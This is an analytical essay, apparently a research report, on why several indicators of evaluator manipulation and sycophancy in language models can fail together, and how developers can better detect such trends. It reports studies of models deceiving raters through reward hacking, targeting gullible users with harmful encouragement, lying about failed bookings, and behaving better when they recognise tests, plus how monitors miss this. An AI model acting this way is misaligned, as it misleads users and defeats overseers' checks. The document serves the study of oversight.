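Measuring the approval-quality gap requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the raters whose approval is being checked. In a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, hurried raters accepted more wrong outputs after RLHF. The researchers could detect this only because they had better checks than the raters did. Three to five readers without a time limit had settled the correct answers, and each program had to pass an average of 34 tests.

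The programming task shows how a blind spot can pass from raters to a model. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program and avoided complicated inputs. To imitate the raters, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. The model then produced wrong programs that passed every test the raters wrote. In one case, its program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests. The program from the model before RLHF passed 58.3% but often failed the rater's first test. A developer who used a few simple tests as an independent check would have missed the problem too.

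Asking another rater would not have helped much, because the raters shared errors. In this task, their verdicts correlated more strongly with one another (0.63) than with whether the program was correct (0.49).

*The Policy Cliff* (2025) restates one question-answering result in which approval rose by 9.4 points while correctness fell by 1.8, widening the gap between them by 11.2 points. If similar raters, also limited to three minutes, had supplied the quality measure, it would also have risen by about 9.4 points, leaving the gap unchanged. This shared error makes the indicator less likely to signal manipulation, and the effect is strongest when the manipulation works best.

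Later work has weakened some of the experiment's findings and supported others. Besides the faults in the question task, Chandna and colleagues found that the programming set-up cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens (word fragments). That limit may have pushed the model towards dense code that raters found hard to read. However, when Wen's team trained a model on actual correctness instead of imitated rater judgments, the model misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was at least part of the cause. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a shopping task. After training on feedback, more than 80% of replies received the top satisfaction rating, but the model also made more unverified claims and more often misled with literally true statements.

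Raters are also poor at catching their own mistakes afterwards. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI replies and then explain their choice. In 200 cases the explanation page secretly presented the rejected reply as the one they had chosen, and 91% of these swaps went unnoticed. Wu also trained reward models on data with some labels swapped. Swapping 10% lowered one model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, a drop few quality checks would detect. A developer therefore shouldn't treat raters' explanations, or a reward model that has learned from them, as separate confirmation of their verdicts.

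The rater pool can affect persuasion evaluations too, because Akbulut and colleagues recruited their participants from crowd-working platforms, where developers also find raters. If people on these platforms became warier of chatbots, both persuasion scores and approval would fall, and these two indicators would stop signaling manipulation for a reason unrelated to the model.

### One AI grader behind several indicators

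Language models do much of the grading. SycEval uses one to judge whether a model has changed its answer to a free-form question, and Google DeepMind's study used one to count manipulative cues. A developer might also use a model to check answers for correctness and to sort users' conversations. If the same model does all of this, its faults affect all four indicators. A grader that is lenient towards the new model will keep the indicators from triggering, while switching to a stricter grader between generations can trigger them all.

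Models tend to be lenient towards their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote each one. To separate favouritism from quality, the researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients.

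Using a different model from the same family does not remove the problem. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, collected 9,312 judgements from four families of open-weight models, with no model judging its own output. In each family, the judge supported that family's answers more than the other judges did, by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points. Familiarity may explain much of this, because text from their own family was easier for judges to predict, and adjusting for that reduced the effect by 61%.

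Graders from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how the two sentences in each of 1,000 pairs were logically related, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. Any two models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

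effective number = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the effective number is 2.2. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Some questions are harder for everybody, but that difference in difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall. By the same formula, ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, so people also share errors, but less than the models do.

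It is unclear how much a developer gains by mixing model families. *SynthAVE* (2026) found that 21 AI judges of product labels were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, so mixing families helped. In Kohli's study the difference was much smaller, and each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined models from different families.

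Using better models as indicators may make shared errors more common. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance, and more accurate models had more errors in common. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the rate of matching wrong answers was 87% on a more recent set of questions, and a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. All these tasks had an agreed answer, so the correlations could be higher or lower when models grade responses for flattery.

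Some persuasion evaluations use language models to play the people being persuaded, so a model's faults can enter an indicator this way as well as through grading. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes a test of influence campaigns in which a version of the model trained only to be helpful scored within the range of one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated. If a model similar to the one simulating the targets had also graded a sycophancy benchmark, agreement between the two tests would have been weak evidence about real people.

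### Tests that models recognise

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better than it does with real users. This would mainly affect the three indicators that a developer can measure before release. Scripted sycophancy benchmarks are probably the most affected because they are easy to recognize as tests: few real users object to an answer by inventing a citation in a fixed format. Deployment reports are largely unaffected. Test awareness usually keeps indicators from triggering, although a model could also behave worse in a test because it concludes that nothing real is at stake.

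Models are good at recognising tests when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and real use and asked which were tests. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. But a model may not consider whether it is being tested unless asked.

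The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others. Recognition may not have caused this difference, since an obviously staged hazard might both arouse suspicion and be easier to avoid. The benchmark's analysis did not find a systematic influence on outcomes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments that altered models' reasoning directly. In one, thoughts about being tested made a model refuse more requests, and in another they reduced covert misbehaviour, but a third found little effect in open-weight models.

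In Anthropic's assessment, Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but it also mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. It may flatter users less, or it may be better at spotting sycophancy tests, and the benchmark score alone cannot distinguish these explanations. A developer cannot solve this just by discarding the replies that mention a test, because a model can recognize a test without saying so. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes did this.

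A developer who suspects that a model recognised a test should treat a good result as missing rather than negative. For example, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to have recognised the evaluation.

### Training against an indicator

Developers who see a bad score naturally train the model to improve it. If the training removes the cause, every indicator should improve. But the training may instead teach the model to avoid whatever the test detects, in which case that indicator and similar ones stop showing a problem even though the cause remains. Suppose a developer trains a model to keep its answers when it meets scripted objections. Its score should also improve on other benchmarks that use scripted objections, and perhaps on AI-graded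 scales of uncritical agreement. But the model could still invent test results to get a rater's approval, which none of these measures would detect.

A related case involves scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers don't want. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but made models more aware of their situation. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising tests. The review of test awareness also cites a study in which training on documents about how evaluations work made models score as safer, even though the models never mentioned being tested. Both results show that a safety score can improve for the wrong reason, though neither concerns flattery or misled raters.

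An indicator that was not used in training therefore gives better evidence that the problem is fixed than one used as a reward, as GPT-5's sycophancy score was.

### News coverage

Publicity makes false alarms more likely. After a widely reported case of chatbot flattery, users know what to look for and where to complain, so complaints, incident records and press inquiries may all rise even if the model hasn't changed. A developer that counted these increases as separate confirmations would be counting the same news story several times. But publicity can also narrow the approval-quality gap, if raters who have read the story become less willing to approve flattering answers.

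No published study seems to have measured this effect for chatbots, so its size is unknown. A developer that keeps an older model in service could estimate it by comparing complaints about the old and new models over the same weeks. If complaints about the older, unchanged model double, publicity is a likely cause, and only a larger rise for the new model would suggest a real difference. Reviewers could also read random samples of conversations from before and after the story without knowing the dates, which would avoid relying on users to complain.

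### The four-indicator example with shared errors

In the earlier example, each of the four indicators had a 10% false alarm rate and a 70% detection rate. Suppose these rates stay the same, but 3 of the 10 points of false alarm come from a fault that sets off all four indicators at once. Similarly, 20 of the 30 points of missed detection come from a fault that silences all four. The remaining errors are independent. When no shared fault occurs, each indicator gives a false alarm with probability q and detects a real trend with probability d, where

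0.03 + 0.97 × q = 0.10, so q = 0.072

0.80 × d = 0.70, so d = 0.875

For the agreement rule, this gives

false alarm rate = 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.072⁴ = 3.0%

detection rate = 0.80 × 0.875⁴ = 47%

The same method gives the rates for the other rules. The figures in brackets are those for independent indicators.

| Alarm if | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| any one fires | 28% (34%) | 80% (99%) |
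| at least two fire | 5.7% (5.2%) | 79% (92%) |
| at least three fire | 3.1% (0.4%) | 74% (65%) |
| all four fire | 3.0% (0.01%) | 47% (24%) |

When all four indicators fire, the likelihood ratio is now about 16 instead of 2,401. A developer who starts with a 10% probability of a real trend ends with 63% instead of 99.6%. With the costs used earlier, 63% is enough to justify an audit but is below the 79% required for an immediate halt.

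When the indicators share their errors, the absence of any signal is also weaker evidence against a real trend. If none of the four fires, the probability of a real trend falls from 10% to 3.0%, whereas with independent indicators it would fall to 0.1%. The single-signal rule now detects only 80% of real trends, because no rule can detect a trend that every indicator misses.

The agreement rule's detection rate has doubled because indicators that miss trends together also tend to catch them together. Supporters of waiting could cite this in the rule's favor, but requiring three indicators instead of four would raise detection from 47% to 74% and add only about 0.1 percentage points to the false alarm rate.

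In the model, a real trend is also more likely when three indicators fire and one stays silent (96%) than when all four fire, because the silence of one means that the fault that sets off all four did not occur. If only one fires, the probability is just 0.3%, because that result rules out the fault that silences all four. Neither figure should guide a real decision, since few faults affect every indicator equally.

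Test recognition is a more realistic case, because it could silence the three indicators measured before release but not the deployment reports. Suppose the shared faults affect only those three, with the same rates as before, and deployment reports are independent. If only the deployment reports fire, the likelihood ratio is

[0.7 × (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125³)] ÷ [0.1 × 0.97 × 0.928³] = 1.8

The probability of a real trend is then 17%, well above the 4.9% at which an audit becomes worthwhile. It would be 2.8% if all four indicators were independent. The developer should therefore not ignore the complaints, even after three good results before release.

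The sizes of these shared faults are invented but not extreme. In the version where they affect all four indicators, any two indicators correlate at 0.28 without a trend and 0.58 with one. The average correlation among Kohli's AI judges lies between these values. Indicators with different raters, graders and tests might do better, while four indicators all relying on one AI grader could do worse.

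### Estimating and reducing dependence

To estimate shared error, a developer needs cases where it already knows the answer. Checking whether its indicators rise together across model generations isn't enough, because a real trend would also make them rise together. To study false alarms, it could run all the indicators repeatedly on an unchanged model, varying the raters, graders and wording. To study misses, it could record which indicators fail together on models deliberately trained to manipulate raters, though the results may not carry over to models that learn to manipulate without being deliberately trained to. One kind of detector had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but when Wen and colleagues tested a detector of this kind on their own model, which had learned to mislead through RLHF, it did little better than guessing.

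Few developers have enough model generations to estimate the correlation between whole indicators, but they can compare individual judgements. If the raters and an AI grader assess the same few hundred outputs, and careful experts establish which are correct, the developer can calculate how often both make the same mistake. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of judges stabilised after about 200 items. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a suitable measure. Of the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong, it calculates the share in which both give the same wrong answer.

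To check a grader for favouritism, the developer should have several graders judge the same outputs. Comparing how one grader rates different models can mislead, because some models are better than others. When Awuni and colleagues made that comparison, Qwen's grader seemed to favour its own family by 16.0 points and Yi's seemed unbiased. When they compared how different graders rated the same family, both showed a bias of 7.6 points.

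Reducing dependence is usually worth more than adding indicators. In the example, the probability of manipulation is 84% when two independent indicators both fire, but 63% when four that share errors all fire. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes don't help much either. In Kohli's study, the reliable methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel lost to correlated errors. Halving the correlation would do more, making the nine judges worth about 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2.

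The developer could start with the approval-quality gap, because a shared error there can hide the gap itself. Experts could check a random sample of approved outputs without a time limit, and the developer could run programs against tests that neither the raters nor the training process has used. For the sycophancy benchmark, it could use a grader from another model family and compare a sample of the grader's verdicts with people's. Gupta and colleagues made such a comparison for 48 replies and found that their AI grader agreed with the majority of four annotators at least as closely as the annotators agreed with one another. This result is some reassurance against errors peculiar to the grader, but the comparison would not reveal errors that the grader and the annotators share.

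Developers can make tests harder to recognise by replaying real conversations instead of using scripts. They can also adjust a model's internal activity. In one experiment in the paper on disposition drift, a model had learned to act differently in tests, and this adjustment made it behave as it did with real users. Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable each test is alongside its results, which would show when several reassuring scores have the same weakness.

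User feedback should be a separate indicator because it contains information that AI graders miss. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models revised flawed answers either with or without seeing a user's feedback on them. The revisions made without the feedback fixed fewer of the flaws, but AI judges often preferred them. A developer that lets an AI grader decide which complaints count may lose much of this independent evidence.

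## Whether waiting for agreement misses real trends

Indicators can miss a real trend even when they have no errors in common. Results from the slowest one may arrive months after the others, users may not notice that a model has misled them, and a study may have too few participants to detect a small change. These problems affect the agreement rule most, because one indicator that fails to show the trend is enough to prevent the alarm.

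### Waiting for the slowest indicator

The agreement rule makes the developer wait for the last indicator to fire, usually the deployment reports. Suppose a trend begins with the developer's release 1 and grows with each release. The sycophancy benchmark fires in tests just before release 1, the approval-quality gap just before release 2, and the persuasion evaluation just before release 3. Reviewers then need eight weeks of conversations with release 3 before the deployment reports fire.

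How many months this takes depends on how often the developer releases models. Google's 2026 schedule provides realistic dates, and the example borrows nothing else from these models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the subject of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), came out in February. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon, Google’s new AI model*, Google unveiled Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon. The announcement of the next model, Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, had appeared by 19 November. If these were releases 1 to 4, the alarm would come at the following times:

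| Alarm if | Date of alarm | Models already released |
|---|---|---|
| any one fires | February, before release 1 | none |
| at least two fire | mid-October, before release 2 | one |
| at least three fire | late October, before release 3 | two |
| all four fire | 23 December | four |

Requiring the fourth indicator delays the alarm by eight weeks, and two more models come out in that time. The same delay would have mattered less earlier in the year, because deployment reports on Gemini 3.1 Pro would have been ready in April, six months before Argon. A fixed delay lets more models through when a developer releases them faster.

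Most of the ten months between the first and last rows is the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Argon. A developer could shorten that part of the delay by testing unfinished versions, or smaller models such as Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Eight weeks is a guess, and the wait could be longer, because Google at first offered Carbon only to selected cybersecurity companies, which would have left reviewers with no ordinary conversations to study. A planned audit can be much faster when the method already exists. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) describes how Princeton researchers repeated an earlier audit of ChatGPT's answers about the US midterm elections. They ran it through 167 users' own accounts between 11 and 14 November and published preliminary results on 24 November. When users asked whom they should have voted for, ChatGPT named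 a better match in 34 of 616 answers, up from 2 of 576 before the election, though some of that rise may come from putting the question in the past tense. With results in two weeks, the alarm in the example would come on 11 November instead of 23 December.

Even when developers can measure an indicator before release, people outside the company may not see the results until later. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card*, dated 7 April 2026, describes a model that was already available to the public.

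Google DeepMind's alert thresholds allow for delay, but only if the distance to the critical level is larger than the growth between regular tests. Suppose the approval-quality gap grows by 3 percentage points per release. In the example, the agreement rule raises the alarm four releases later than the single-signal rule, so its thresholds would need to be about 12 points lower to give the same protection. Lower thresholds produce more false alarms, which requiring agreement was meant to prevent. A simpler remedy is a deadline, after which the developer decides using whatever results it has.

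### Manipulation that users do not notice

A deadline does not help if deployment reports come in on time but show nothing. The number of complaints depends on more than the amount of manipulation:

complaints = manipulative conversations × share of users who notice × share of those who report it

Suppose a model manipulates users in 10,000 of every million conversations, 10% of those users notice, and 5% of those who notice complain. The developer receives 50 complaints per million conversations. If the next model manipulates twice as often but only 5% of the manipulated users notice, the developer still receives 50. An agreement rule that requires complaints to rise would not raise an alarm.

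Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how training could produce this kind of manipulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained small open-weight models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model learned to imitate the conversations with the highest ratings and avoid those with the lowest. In one setting, it acted as a therapist to users who wanted to do something harmful, and it learned to encourage them. In another, it tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and it learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had gone through safety training.

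The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by dividing users into "gameable" ones, who rewarded harmful encouragement, and others, who did not. When only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It recognised gameable users from background notes about their character. In a version with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the notes differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to use this detail even though it had nothing to do with gullibility.

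Williams and colleagues ran the trained models through two sycophancy benchmarks and one toxicity benchmark. One of the sycophancy benchmarks used 1,070 quiz questions to test whether a user's hint changed the model's accuracy. The other used 210 poems, arguments and mathematical solutions to test whether the model gave more favorable feedback on work that the user liked or had written. Training often had no effect on any of the benchmark scores, even when every user was gameable. When 2% were gameable, the therapy model's scores did not differ from the original model's. Any rule that required a change in these scores before raising an alarm would have missed a model that encouraged drug use.

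The benchmarks missed the harmful behaviour even though it extended to topics the models had not trained on, and sometimes to entirely different settings. For example, one model that had learned to give harmful advice also consistently lied about bookings.

The remedies the researchers tried could make detection harder. Adding standard safety data to the training improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. When another language model was used to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking model stopped lying about its success but learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to recognise as manipulation.

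This experiment shows that targeted manipulation can arise from training on feedback, but not that it is common. The users were simulated, the largest model had 27 billion parameters, and some situations were artificial. Targeting individuals also requires information about them, and a model usually has none about the paid raters who judge it. The danger is therefore greatest when a company trains on feedback from its own users, especially if the model has access to earlier conversations.

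Later experiments with real people support the idea that users often fail to notice manipulation. In The Media Online's *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026), two computer scientists describe their own study, in which 179 people did everyday tasks with one of three chatbots. One of the chatbots inserted undisclosed advertisements into its answers. The advertisements influenced people's product choices, and most participants did not realise that the chatbot was manipulating them.

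User ratings can improve when a model misleads people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and collaborative than those who heard the case against it, and they reported more trust in AI. A developer that looked only at these ratings would have preferred the misleading version. The models had permission to lie, and one, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies. Later corrections reversed the effect, so at least some harm from a late alarm may be repairable.

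A developer can look for hidden manipulation without relying on users to report it. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting suspicious conversations from the training data, because general benchmarks may not contain what triggers the behaviour. In their experiment, an AI judge recognised open encouragement of harm but often missed subtle steering. Only the developer has these conversations, so outsiders cannot make this check.

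### The Gemini 3 Pro results

A study can also be too small to detect a trend. In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported two results about manipulation by Gemini 3 Pro, and only one was worse than for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The result that worsened was propensity, meaning how often the model used manipulative cues. The company counted these cues in conversations with people and in simulated conversations where another chatbot played a user with a decision to make. In the simulated control condition, the company instructed Gemini only to help the user decide. In the adversarial condition, it told Gemini to push a particular position and listed manipulative tactics Gemini could use. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro in both conditions, although the company did not publish the frequencies.

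To measure efficacy, the company ran a smaller test like the one described earlier, with 610 people recruited online. Some talked with a chatbot in the adversarial condition, and the rest read flashcards as a control. Gemini 3 Pro was not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the results were not close to the alert thresholds.

Google DeepMind saw no evidence that the additional cues made Gemini 3 Pro more effective. It judged the model acceptable for deployment and said it would keep monitoring the cues and explore further mitigations. It relied mainly on efficacy because its critical level for manipulation concerns misuse. That was reasonable for its purpose, and the company's later study of 10,101 people also found that cues did not consistently predict success. But for evaluator manipulation, the rise in the control condition is more worrying. Nobody had asked Gemini to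 persuade anyone in that condition, so the cues may have been habits from training. Under a rule that required propensity and efficacy to rise together, that rise would not trigger an alarm.

### How large a change the study could detect

Whether the efficacy result is reassuring depends on how many people talked with each model. The report gives 421 people in the adversarial condition and 189 in the control condition "for each model", but these add up to 610, the total for the whole study. It is therefore unclear whether each model had 421 people in the adversarial condition or the two models shared them.

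For a yes-or-no outcome, such as signing a petition, the smallest difference between two models that a study can reliably detect is about

2.8 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share of people who say yes and n is the number of people per model. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the usual 5% significance test, and 0.84, which gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If p is near 50%, the two readings of the report give

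421 people per model: 2.8 × √(0.5 ÷ 421) = 9.6 percentage points

210 people per model: 2.8 × √(0.5 ÷ 210) = 13.7 percentage points

A real rise of 5 points would reach significance only 31% of the time with 421 people per model, and less than 20% of the time with 210. The study could therefore rule out a large increase in efficacy, but not a modest one. The numeric opinion scores may have been more sensitive, because they record small shifts that a yes-or-no question misses.

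A modest rise matters more if it continues. Suppose efficacy rises by 5 points with every generation, and the developer tests 421 people per model. A comparison between one generation and the next would miss the rise more than two-thirds of the time. If the developer kept the same old model as its baseline, the difference would be 10 points after two generations, with an 83% chance of detection, and 15 points after three, with a 99% chance.

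Low power is especially damaging when a developer requires agreement. Suppose all four indicators have a 31% chance of detecting a real rise and a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, and their errors are independent. The developer could count how many fire, or pool the results by adding up the four standardised changes and testing the total once:

| Alarm if | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
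| any one fires | 9.6% | 77% |
| at least two fire | 0.4% | 36% |
| all four fire | 0.00004% | 0.9% |
| the pooled result is significant | 2.5% | 83% |

The agreement rule would miss more than 99% of these trends. Pooling does much better because four small increases in the same direction are unlikely to be chance, even if none is significant alone. This is a strong argument for weighing evidence instead of counting alarms, provided the trend affects all four indicators. If it affects only one, pooling dilutes that signal with noise from the other three.

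Targeted manipulation is even harder to detect in an average. Suppose a new model gains 30 points of undeserved approval from 2% of users and none from the rest. Overall approval rises by 0.6 points, which would take about 109,000 ratings per model to detect. Among the targeted users alone, 44 ratings per model would be enough. A company with millions of users can easily collect 109,000 ratings, but many other things could move average approval by 0.6 points. The company would learn more by comparing groups of users, but it would need to know which groups to compare.

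For untargeted persuasion, a developer can solve the problem by recruiting more people. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,600 people per model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people across two experiments and found clear differences, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 6,923 people to compare models with human persuaders. Studies of this size are expensive for a university but not for a company that trains frontier models.

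### Later Gemini models

Later reports do not show whether the rise in manipulative cues continued. In February 2026, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro's highest odds ratio for changing beliefs was 3.6, the same as Gemini 3 Pro's and below the alert threshold. If 25% of people changed their view after reading the flashcards, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 55% did so after talking with the model. The model card gives no figure for manipulative cues.

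Efficacy could also have risen or fallen noticeably between the two models even though their published odds ratios are equal, because the estimates are imprecise. With 421 people talking to the model, 189 reading flashcards, and the same 25% baseline, the 95% confidence interval around an odds ratio of 3.6 would run from about 2.5 to 5.3.

Gemini 4 Argon's safety report, from October 2026, is far longer, at 217 pages. But Mowshowitz complains that it compares Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always comes out ahead. He considers the sycophancy results the clearest case. Changing the baseline makes a trend hard to follow, even if every comparison is accurate. Argon is also much more aware of being tested than earlier models, so a fall in its sycophancy score would be harder to interpret.

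### Evidence that waiting costs little

The best evidence for waiting comes from an experiment that imitated slow, hidden influence. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. The hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

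Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force users into a persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reaches a similar conclusion from the lack of visible effects, arguing that if models were as persuasive in practice as in studies, we should have seen their influence by now, since every political campaign and intelligence agency can use them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also doubts that persuasive ability will easily become real-world influence.

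If they are right, a developer loses little by waiting a few months for a second persuasion result, and it would halt a release only if a real trend were highly probable. But this reasoning applies much better to political persuasion than to evaluator manipulation. The economic policy came up only occasionally, whereas a model that misleads its raters can do so in every answer they judge. The harm reported after the GPT-4o update also didn't depend on changing anyone's politics.

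The result also shows how hard it is to detect a slow effect. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them could reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more on a yes-or-no question. Detecting a 1-point difference would take about 39,000 people per group, or fewer if the analysis adjusted for people's earlier opinions. Tadepalli's argument has the same weakness, because hidden influence this small would probably leave no visible trace in the world either.

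An average of 1 point could also hide a serious effect on a few people. It could mean that everyone became slightly more likely to change sides, or that 2% of people became 50 points more likely to do so. Williams and colleagues' targeted model would produce the second pattern. To tell the two apart, researchers would need time and would have to know in advance who might be susceptible. The experiment lasted eight weeks, while Google released Argon, Carbon and Neon within about five weeks.

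## How safety cases combine several lines of evidence

A rule for when to raise an alarm also determines when a developer carries on. If the alarm requires all four indicators to fire, the developer carries on whenever any one of them does not, even if that indicator could never have detected the manipulation in question.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It reverses the burden of proof. The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power, where the operator has to show that a plant is safe, instead of an inspector having to show that it is dangerous. Engineers call each separate line of argument for the same claim a leg. A defeater is a specific doubt that would undermine a claim if it were true. An unexplained worrying result is a defeater, and it counts against the claim until somebody answers it, however good the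 other results are.

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, compare a two-legged safety argument to two protection systems guarding the same plant. An assessor can reject the claim because of either leg, just as either system can shut the plant down. The developer needs both legs to agree before declaring the model safe, but one leg is enough to raise the alarm.

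### An invented safety case

Suppose a developer wants to release a model for conversation and programming. The developer's main claim is that the model does not mislead raters more than the previous model did. The first line of evidence is the approval-quality gap, measured with fresh raters and with experts who had no time limit. The second is the training record, which shows that the model's programs were rewarded for passing hidden tests, so code that only looked right would have received little reward.

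The gap has widened from 4 to 9 percentage points in programming but has not changed in conversation. The sycophancy benchmark, the persuasion evaluation and complaints from a limited trial show nothing unusual. The developer would release the model under the agreement rule, but in the safety case the wider gap directly contradicts the main claim. The three good results do not resolve this contradiction, because none of those measures would detect faulty code that looks correct.

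The developer therefore looks for a specific explanation and finds that the experts tested the programs with an outdated software library. The library lacks some functions that only the new model uses, so correct programs may have failed. The developer updates the library and repeats the tests. If the gap returns to about 4 points, the developer has answered the defeater and records how. If the gap stays at 9, the developer can retrain the model or release it for conversation only, because a safety case covers a stated use and the developer can narrow that use.

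This is close to the single-signal rule, but a defeater does not have to be a strong signal. The unease of OpenAI's testers before the GPT-4o update would qualify, although nobody had measured it. However, somebody has to answer every doubt. In the four-indicator example, 34% of models with no real trend set off at least one indicator, so about one in three sound releases would need an explanation. The developer also judges its own explanations, and a company that wants to release a model may accept a poor one.

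### Two legs for the same claim

Bloomfield and Littlewood give the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain as a real example of a two-legged argument. The argument addressed how often the software in the reactor's primary protection system might fail when needed. One leg relied on the quality of the process that produced the software, and the other on examining and testing the finished product.

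A second line of evidence is useful because more evidence of the same kind eventually stops helping. If a system handles 4,603 test demands without failing, an assessor can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand demands, provided that the test demands were representative of real operation. If the assessor is only 99% sure that they were representative, the doubt roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%. Running more tests cannot bring it below 1%, because they all depend on the same assumption. Similarly, putting ten times as many questions through a scripted sycophancy benchmark makes the score more precise, but it doesn't reduce the doubt about whether the script resembles real conversations.

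How much the second leg helps depends on whether the two could be wrong together. Let d₁ and d₂ be the doubt that each leg leaves on its own. If the legs are independent, then

remaining doubt = d₁ × d₂

so two legs that each leave 10% doubt leave 1% together. If nobody knows how the legs depend on each other, probability theory guarantees only that

max(0, d₁ + d₂ − 1) ≤ remaining doubt ≤ min(d₁, d₂)

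For two legs with 10% doubt each, the probability that both fail lies between 0 and 10%, limits known as the Fréchet bounds. The upper limit applies when both legs fail in exactly the same circumstances. Adding more legs with 10% doubt each does not lower that limit.

The range of possible confidence in a claim is wider when the lines of evidence are weak. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example with two lines of evidence that each provide 49% confidence. Multiplying the doubts gives 74% confidence in the claim, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

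Bloomfield and Littlewood think the legs of a safety case will seldom be independent, and they cite an example from physics. For more than a century, physicists around the world measured constants such as the speed of light and checked one another's work, but still overestimated the accuracy of their values. In theory, dependence can help if an engineer knows the weakness of one leg and designs the other to avoid it.

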